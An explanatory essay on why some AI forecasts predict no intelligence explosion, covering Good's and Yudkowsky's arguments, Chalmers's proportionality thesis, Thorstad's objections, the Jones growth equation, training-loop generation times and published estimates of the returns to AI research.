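# Why some AI forecasts contain no intelligence explosion

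## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does a forecast without one say?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. The idea dates from the early 1960s and was long the standard account of how machines would overtake people. In that account, once machines can design better machines, progress accelerates, and AI far beyond the best human minds arrives soon after AI that equals a skilled person. Many forecasts contain no intelligence explosion, including some by people who expect AI to change nearly everything. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI researchers as divided over the risks of an explosion, its timing and whether one is possible.

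### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good seems to assume that if people could design the first one, a better designer could design a better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by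 the end of the twentieth century.

Good also answered a speaker on British television who had argued that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since human brains are easier to make the usual way. In this less often quoted reply, Good said that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed that going from the latent intelligence of a baby to that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Both claims are about size and expense, and neither requires a machine to redesign anything. If they are right, superintelligence follows human-level AI quickly with or without a runaway, so a forecaster can accept them without predicting an intelligence explosion.

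The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say its origin is unclear but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it, and perhaps coining it, in 2001. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says Yudkowsky meant improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, not just its performance at a task. Under this definition, a program that gets better at chess improves recursively only if it also gets better at finding ways to improve.

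Yudkowsky developed the idea in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that human brains have stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years while knowledge accumulated. In his account, farming, science and computers improved what people knew and owned, but not the brain itself. An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would improve the thinking that produces further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 10 percent a year, $100 grows to $200 in ten years if the owner keeps the interest as cash, and to about $259 if the owner reinvests it.

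Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement could stall without causing an explosion. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code, but it gains perhaps 50 percent once and nothing after that. He doubted that a self-improving AI would progress at a pace people find comfortable, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He concluded that it should "either flatline or FOOM", where "foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.

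Earlier in the same debate, Hanson had cited an opposing example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The case weakens the inference that a small group will outpace the rest of the world because its tools help it build better tools. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's version of the argument, because nothing Engelbart built could improve the minds using it.

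### Where the argument can fail

Good's reasoning is fairly secure up to "could design even better machines", but his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs another premise. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. He called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in the designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky (2013) used Chalmers's term in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he defended the case for an explosion but conceded that its size and speed were an open quantitative problem.

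A simple example shows why the premise matters. Suppose a machine 10 percent better than its human designers builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each successor does the same. After twenty such gains, ability has grown nearly sevenfold. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never reaches 22 percent.

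If each generation brings the same gain and takes as long as the last, progress compounds steadily but doesn't accelerate. For progress to speed up, the gains have to grow or the generations get shorter. That is why *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations need not imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on time and resources. Cunningham and colleagues identify two gaps in Good's argument: ideas may become harder to find, or some input that AI cannot replace may hold back the loop.

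### The terms

Human-level AI can do essentially all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. A single system could do the jobs of a tax accountant, a chip designer and a historian. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at essentially all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Many authors call roughly these two levels AGI and ASI, though their thresholds vary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement could make the transition from one to the other "explosive", particularly if AI can improve many of its own capabilities with full autonomy.

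Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer uses. Developers use training compute to make a model. They use experiment compute to test research ideas, for instance by training a dozen small models that each differ in one detail. They use inference compute to run finished models, for example to answer customers or to write code for the next model. Training the final product can take a small share of a developer's hardware. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay on what might stop an intelligence explosion, quotes a figure that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics chips to train Llama 3.

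Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a benchmark. By 2026, better methods had cut the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, halving it about every nine months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that uses ten times the compute and trains four times as efficiently has forty times the effective compute.

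Capability itself is harder to measure. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because leading models may score near zero on a new test and almost solve it eighteen months later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can place a model that fails an old test on the same scale as a later model that easily passes it. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, which it calls the AI's time horizon. An AI with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

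Two narrower terms distinguish the feedback loop from other causes of AI progress. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. A lab whose progress speeds up only because it keeps doubling its staff and data centers doesn't have it. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. For example, AI systems doing research in an existing data center might find better training methods faster and faster.

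### Three curves

Let capability start at 1, on whatever scale, and ask when it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Capability reaches | Steady exponential growth | Growth that keeps accelerating | A burst that fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 4 years | 3 years | 1½ years |
| 8 | 6 years | 3½ years | 3½ years |
| 16 | 8 years | 3¾ years | 7½ years |

With steady growth, every doubling takes two years. The accelerating column follows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) revisits. In this model, AI does the work of doubling computer speeds and the faster computers speed up the AI, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the fading burst, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

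The accelerating and fading curves both reach 8 at three and a half years, and the fading curve is ahead until then. Anyone judging by height in the early years would have wrongly expected the fading curve to stay ahead. The difference is visible much sooner in the lengths of the doublings, because the third doubling takes half a year on the accelerating curve and two years on the fading one.

Taken literally, Solomonoff's model reaches infinity after four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone working on such models believes that part. The model stops holding before then, either because capability nears a ceiling or because the feedback loop cannot run any faster. Authors also define "explosion" differently, so two people can agree on the whole curve and still disagree about whether it contains one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities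 that go to infinity in finite time. In 1962, Good used "explosive" to mean only progress far faster than any science had ever seen, so a burst that later fades could qualify.

The shape of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence that would settle which description is better. Partly for this reason, many models of self-improvement instead track algorithmic efficiency, where a doubling has a definite meaning.

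### How a forecast comes to lack an explosion

Some forecasters extend a trend without modeling the feedback from AI helping to build AI. For example, they see that the time horizon has doubled at a regular pace for several years and assume it will keep doing so. This has some justification, because AI has contributed to its own development for a long time and the past trend includes that contribution. But the method cannot account for a change in the strength of the feedback. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. As Enrico Fermi's team drew out a control rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose and flattened out each time. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level began doubling every two minutes. Extrapolating from the earlier readings would have predicted another plateau. A forecast made this way is not evidence against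 an intelligence explosion, because the forecaster did not consider whether one would happen.

Others model the feedback loop and find it too weak. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent, and they estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is around 9 percent. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). Both estimates are from September 2026 and describe the loop at that time. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop appears to be strengthening and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

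A forecaster can also think the feedback is strong but expect something to delay or cap it. AI might do nine-tenths of the research very well but have to wait for people to finish the rest, or regulators might slow its use. In 1962, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work, though he thought there probably was none. Unlike a cap, a delay may only postpone the explosion, so a forecast that stops in 2035 can leave out one that its author fully expects in 2040.

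Actual arguments tend to mix these reasons. *State of play of AI progress* responded to AI 2027, a scenario in which automated researchers speed up AI development many times over. It objected that machine learning research depends on intuition and poking around in data, that progress tracks growing compute too closely for AI research to become self-accelerating, and that companies won't hand billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute to automated researchers. It predicted "a ton of progress" without an obvious acceleration. One reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied that AIs able to beat people at the whole of AI research would, by definition, also beat them at the messy parts. That reply seems right about the messy parts, which would then delay an acceleration rather than weaken it. Better research judgment does not obviously solve the separate problem of scarce compute.

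### Fast change without an explosion

A forecast without an intelligence explosion can still predict drastic change. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, says in a preface that he is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen, but he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon. Either way, he writes, "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike". Steady growth supports his expectation, since anything that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a similar outcome called "intelligence combustion", a view it attributes roughly to Hanson. In that scenario, AI does a growing share of the world's thinking, no single system gets far ahead of the others, and the world economy's doubling time eventually falls to between a month and a year.

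Smith also wonders how much the debate matters in practice. It may matter little for where AI ends up, but it matters a good deal for how long people have between human-level AI and superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that rapid self-improvement would mean larger jumps between one model and the next, with less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. It would also widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind.

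## When does AI improving AI speed up, and when does it fade?

Better AI can do more research on AI, but the improvements that remain are harder to find. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and it fades if capacity grows more slowly. Economists had already made this comparison for ordinary research, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

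### The Jones equation

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to AI in this form, apart from a constant:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labor, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine the shape of the curve.

λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another. Jones's model doesn't allow λ above 1.

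β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a team of constant size produces steady exponential growth. If β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves with each doubling of efficiency. Jones assumed that β is above 0, so a team of constant size makes slower and slower percentage progress. Steady growth then requires a growing workforce, and Jones suggested that technology had risen exponentially because population had. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken an ever larger research effort.

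The returns to research, r, combine the two exponents and measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An equivalent definition in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is that doubling the inputs multiplies the output by 2^r, so output quadruples when r is 2.

In the Jones equation, r equals λ/β. When λ is 1, summing the equation over time shows that A^β, where A is efficiency, grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that total doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. When λ is below 1 and the workforce grows at a steady rate, A doubles λ/β times each time the workforce doubles. If r is 1.5 and the number of researchers doubles every three years, efficiency doubles every two years.

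### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose AI can do this research as well as people can. The size of the workforce then depends on how much compute the lab gives it and how efficiently the AI uses that compute. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, following recent work by the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Research labor becomes compute multiplied by efficiency, L = C × A. A data center that runs 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 of them once efficiency doubles, without a single new chip. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

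growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With the stock of chips fixed, only the last factor changes. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the workforce's output by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next percentage gain by 2^β. So growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. It stays exponential if r is 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β in the rate of improvement. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, but the two values otherwise differ. With λ at 1, a λ/β of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5, and a λ/β of 0.7 gives about 0.57.

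The derivation assumes that methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model also reduce the compute needed to run it. It leaves out the separate compute that experiments need, which makes acceleration look easier than it may be. It also counts only increases in the amount of AI labor, not in how smart the AI is, which may make acceleration look harder than it is. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI workforce could at any point also work on making itself more intelligent.

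The value of r can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues let these exponents change as research proceeds, so acceleration can end when returns fall or when a scarce input starts to limit progress. For example, a lab's r could be 1.5 this year and 0.8 three years later.

### How quickly the curves separate

If λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

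| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 32-fold efficiency (5 doublings) | Time to 1,024-fold efficiency (10 doublings) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

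At r = 0.7, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer. Progress never stops, but ten doublings take 27 years instead of the five they would take at a constant pace.

At r = 1.2, ideas still get harder to find. Each doubling takes 78 percent more research than the last, but a workforce twice as large finishes it in 11 percent less time. The doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 55 months. At r = 2, the total is about 20 months.

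No real process reaches the infinite end of that series. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth slowed long before that date.

Even if r is above 1, the available improvements may run out before progress accelerates dramatically. At r = 1.2, efficiency has to rise 64-fold before it doubles twice as fast as it did at the start, compared with fourfold at r = 2. Someone who thinks r is slightly above 1 but that only five or six doublings remain could reasonably forecast no intelligence explosion.

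Duplicated effort slows the acceleration further. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and r is still 1.2, each doubling is only about 6 percent shorter than the last, and the doubling times add up to 107 months. So in this model r alone determines whether growth accelerates, but two people who agree on r can still differ by years on the timing if they assume different values of λ.

### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's objection

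We can't tell from the algebra whether the returns are high enough. The classic philosophical argument that they are relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which implies that returns do not diminish from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation takes the same amount of time, growth is steady, which is the r = 1 case.

Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The thesis would fail if intelligence had a ceiling, if each gain in intelligence led to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems were not much better at design. Two years later, in a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

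In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argued in detail that defenders of an explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't justified. He was addressing a strong version of the hypothesis, in which machine intelligence keeps accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude above the human level. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

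Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, describes Thorstad's two answers. First, the example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't support a claim about every later stage. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design a computer, so the example may concern design talent rather than intelligence. Both answers seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct evidence.

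Thorstad's more general objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing gets harder once the fish near the surface are caught. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Transistor counts on computer chips kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad grants that AI could cope better than people with the amount a researcher has to know. But he argues that the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many cycles of self-improvement.

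The best reply accepts nearly all of this. Thorstad's point about problems and agents is correct about β, which does not depend on who does the research. But r also depends on how much the work gains from more researchers, and when AI improves AI, the research itself supplies more of them. AI researchers that double their own efficiency can run twice as many copies on the same chips, whereas doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. Since r already accounts for diminishing returns, growth accelerates despite them if r is above 1.

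In Thorstad's own chip example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress kept its pace, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though ideas in chip design became much harder to find. This doesn't establish r for AI software, but it shows that falling research productivity alone doesn't imply an r below 1.

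Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar objection in a discussion below Harris's text. Sevilla wrote that, even with strong diminishing returns to innovation, standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn output into more AI workers. Hyperbolic growth approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad replied that the paper had presented diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle, and that defenders of the hypothesis still needed a strong argument that would overcome all five.

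Thorstad's answer is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. He has shown that Chalmers's argument does not establish an explosion, but not that the returns are too low for one. The two sides also define the hypothesis differently. *Rebooting the singularity*, a response to recent critics by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, describes it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. That claim requires much less evidence than the claim that machines will be as far above people as people are above mice.

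### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the Jones equation, any r above 1 produces a curve with a vertical asymptote, a date at which efficiency would become infinite. Ord shows that the asymptote is an artifact of the equation's form, and that growth can accelerate without one.

Suppose the nth doubling takes 6/n months, so the first four take 6, 3, 2 and 1½ months. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so the curve has no vertical asymptote. A smooth version of this pattern arises when the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). Ord suggests that A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the population grows because they learn from one another.

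Such a curve can grow quickly even without an asymptote. It reaches a thousandfold improvement in about 18 months, while the r = 1.2 curve, which does have an asymptote, takes 38 months. The r = 1.2 curve would overtake it only after more than 5,000 doublings, far beyond anything physically meaningful.

Ord thinks that if improvement is continuous, this middle ground between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and a little duplicated effort or scarcity of ideas could easily push a process out of it. The middle ground becomes much wider once the model includes the time each loop takes.

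### The time round the loop

The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately made every AI researcher better. In practice, an AI system finds a better training method, and a lab must train a new model with it before that model can start on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker has a generation time too. If the two are thirty meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but in AI research the steps can last months or years.

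If each loop of AI improving AI takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot reach an asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date, however large the gains. A three-month loop can repeat only forty times in ten years, and forty finite gains add up to a finite total. With a fixed loop time, a rule that would produce an asymptote if improvement were continuous can still produce growth much faster than exponential.

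An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds of AI improving AI in a finite time. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if two conditions both hold. The rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough that their total time is finite, and the gains must add up to more than any fixed limit. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on take two years in total. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shorten towards zero, but too slowly, so their total time has no limit.

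Growth has a vertical asymptote if capability increases without limit as a finite date approaches. This depends on how quickly the improvement cycles shorten, and surprisingly little on the size of each gain. Adding the same small amount each cycle is enough if the cycles shorten fast enough. If every cycle takes the same time, there is no asymptote, even when each gain exceeds all the earlier ones combined. Solomonoff's toy model has an asymptote because its generation time keeps halving.

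Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A lab that trains one model every three months could improve efficiency twofold with one model, fourfold with the next and sixteenfold with the one after. Its average doubling time would fall from three months to three weeks, while its generation time stayed at three months.

### What this means for training runs

Training is a likely example of a step that AI can shorten but not eliminate. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a case in which AI systems keep finding ways to make the next training run faster. If they could do this forever, the time each loop takes would shrink towards zero. Ord expects it to level off at some minimum above zero, and notes that Eth and Davidson do not claim the improvements could continue forever.

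Labs also have to trade off shorter training runs against better models. If a lab with a fixed stock of chips doubles its training efficiency, it can train an equally capable model in half the time, train for the same time with twice the effective compute, or split the gain between the two. If it always chose the shorter run, it would finish each model faster than the last, but the models wouldn't become more capable.

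In Ord's examples, improving the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades. The fast improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower improvements also advance. *What Improves, Who Drives It* adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking each new system may require more resources.

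To see how much a fixed delay slows progress, take r = 2 and λ = 1 again, with the same starting speed, but suppose every training run lasts three months. The AI researchers keep finding better methods during a run, but their own ability stays at the level of the last finished model.

| | Efficiency after 18 months | Time to reach 1,024-fold efficiency | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers improve continuously | 68-fold | 20 months | At 20.5 months |
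| New model every 3 months | 12-fold | 27 months | None |
| New model every 6 months | Over 7-fold | 33 months | None |

The delay removes the asymptote but not the acceleration, and it postpones the thousandfold improvement by only seven months, or thirteen with the longer runs. But the later numbers are hard to believe, because with a new model every three months, efficiency would have to rise more than fivefold between months 24 and 27 and about eighteenfold over the next three. A shortage of compute for experiments might well cap the gain per run before then.

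Ord thinks a more modest course is plausible, in which each round of research improves AI by a fixed proportion and the rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum length. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds, then becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as the possible improvements run out.

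The acceleration in this account is temporary, but progress may still be extremely fast after it ends. If each trip around the loop brings a 50 percent improvement and takes a year, AI improves by half in a year. If the same trip takes a month, AI improves about 130-fold in a year. The claim that training runs will always take some time is therefore a good argument against infinitely fast progress, but it does little to rule out very fast progress.

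### What an observer could tell from inside

Ord points out that a growth rate can keep rising without the curve ever reaching a vertical asymptote, although in the usual economic models a rising rate would suggest one. For example, a measure of AI capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, with the rate rising by ten percentage points every month.

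Weak returns over one stretch don't rule out an asymptote either, because that depends on the curve's entire course, and returns can strengthen later. Ord still treats high returns over some range as evidence for an explosion and low returns as evidence against one, but says this evidence is limited without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

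The choice of measure can also mislead. As an AI system's reliability at one kind of task approaches 100 percent, the average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes at that kind of task. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in METR's test, but an AI that achieved it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

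Ord therefore recommends tracking the generation time directly. One possible policy would require leading AI companies to report how long their loops currently take, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which a model practices tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

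## How fast do the returns to AI research diminish?

The best-known measurements of falling research returns come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) studied research on computer chips, crops and medicine, and across the US economy. They measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Research productivity, which they define as the rate of improvement divided by this effort, fell sharply in almost every case they studied.

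This study is the source of the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research mentioned earlier. The industry increased its research effort by roughly 7 percent a year for four decades to keep transistor counts doubling at the same pace. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth.

The earlier calculation from Thorstad's numbers gives an r of about 5 for chips. For the whole economy, r is about a third, because productivity grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year while research effort grew by more than 4 percent. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but r was far above the threshold of 1 for chips and far below it for the economy. Neither value can replace a measurement of r for AI software.

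### Estimating r from growth rates

If efficiency has grown at a steady pace, the effects of rising difficulty and rising research effort in the Jones equation must have cancelled out. This happens when β times the growth of efficiency equals λ times the growth of effort, which rearranges to:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

So a researcher can estimate r without knowing λ or β, which can't be estimated separately from the available data. Ho and Whitfill note in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that some earlier estimates of λ are above 1, which is impossible in Jones's model.

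The growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so doubling each year counts as 0.69 and tripling as 1.1. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of about 0.85, a little faster than doubling each year. Training efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1. If staff were the only research input, r would be 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3.

The formula assumes steady progress, so dividing the two rates gives an r that is too low if progress sped up during the period and too high if it slowed down. Ho and Whitfill think the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have been such a speed-up.

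How fast efficiency grows is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Such estimates require knowing how much compute each model used and how capable it was, but labs often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests used to measure capability. One line fitted to only a handful of models implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

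Much of the earlier work assumed threefold growth. Assuming tenfold growth instead roughly doubles r if the estimate of research effort stays the same, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3.

### What the published estimates say

When estimating r, Davidson counts only cognitive research inputs, not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Other authors count inputs differently, so estimates of r do not always measure the same thing.

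Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put r for computer chess at 0.83. Chess has unusually good data because program ratings track improvement over time, whereas only an average rate of improvement is available for language models. Eth and Davidson, in a report on automating AI research (2025), give a range of 1 to 4 for AI software. Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden use 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, r falls as software approaches the limits of what any method could achieve, so even if progress accelerates at first, it later slows.

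Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, and got an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. They also measured research effort from OpenAI's staff and compute, and those inputs imply an r of about 0.96. The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.07 for what the paper calls efficiency returns, one of its two conditions for an explosion.

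| Estimate | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | AI software | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI software once AI does the research | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision, effort from papers | 1.26 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, effort from papers | 1.89 (90% interval entirely above 1) |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, effort from OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 |
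| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models, effort from staff and compute | About 1 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of AI research | 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) |

Most of these values are close to the threshold of 1, where small errors matter most. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the estimates assume that efficiency triples every year, and an error in that assumption would shift them all together. Tadepalli ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a software intelligence explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

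The value of 1.89, which looks like the strongest evidence for an explosion, depends on counting papers. A count of language papers misses work from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections (shortcuts between layers), which owe much to computer vision research. The count also reflects little of the work done by people who train models at companies and never publish.

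Measuring only the leading labs, however, leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than at the labs, so including it would lower the measured growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill don't know how large this correction should be, partly because nobody has good records of how much compute academics used.

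A more recent analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looks at spending instead. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is a claim about β, which every estimate in the table already takes into account.

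### Why counting compute pushes r below 1

One way compute affects the estimate is by changing the measured growth of research effort. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at about 1.3 a year, faster than its staff at 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight, so total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an estimate of 0.96, compared with 1.3 from staff alone.

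The second effect is larger. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so only one of the two inputs to research increases. Ho and Whitfill start with a simple case in which research effort equals labor to the power of one-third times experiment compute to the power of two-thirds. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by about a quarter, because twice as many researchers share the same chips.

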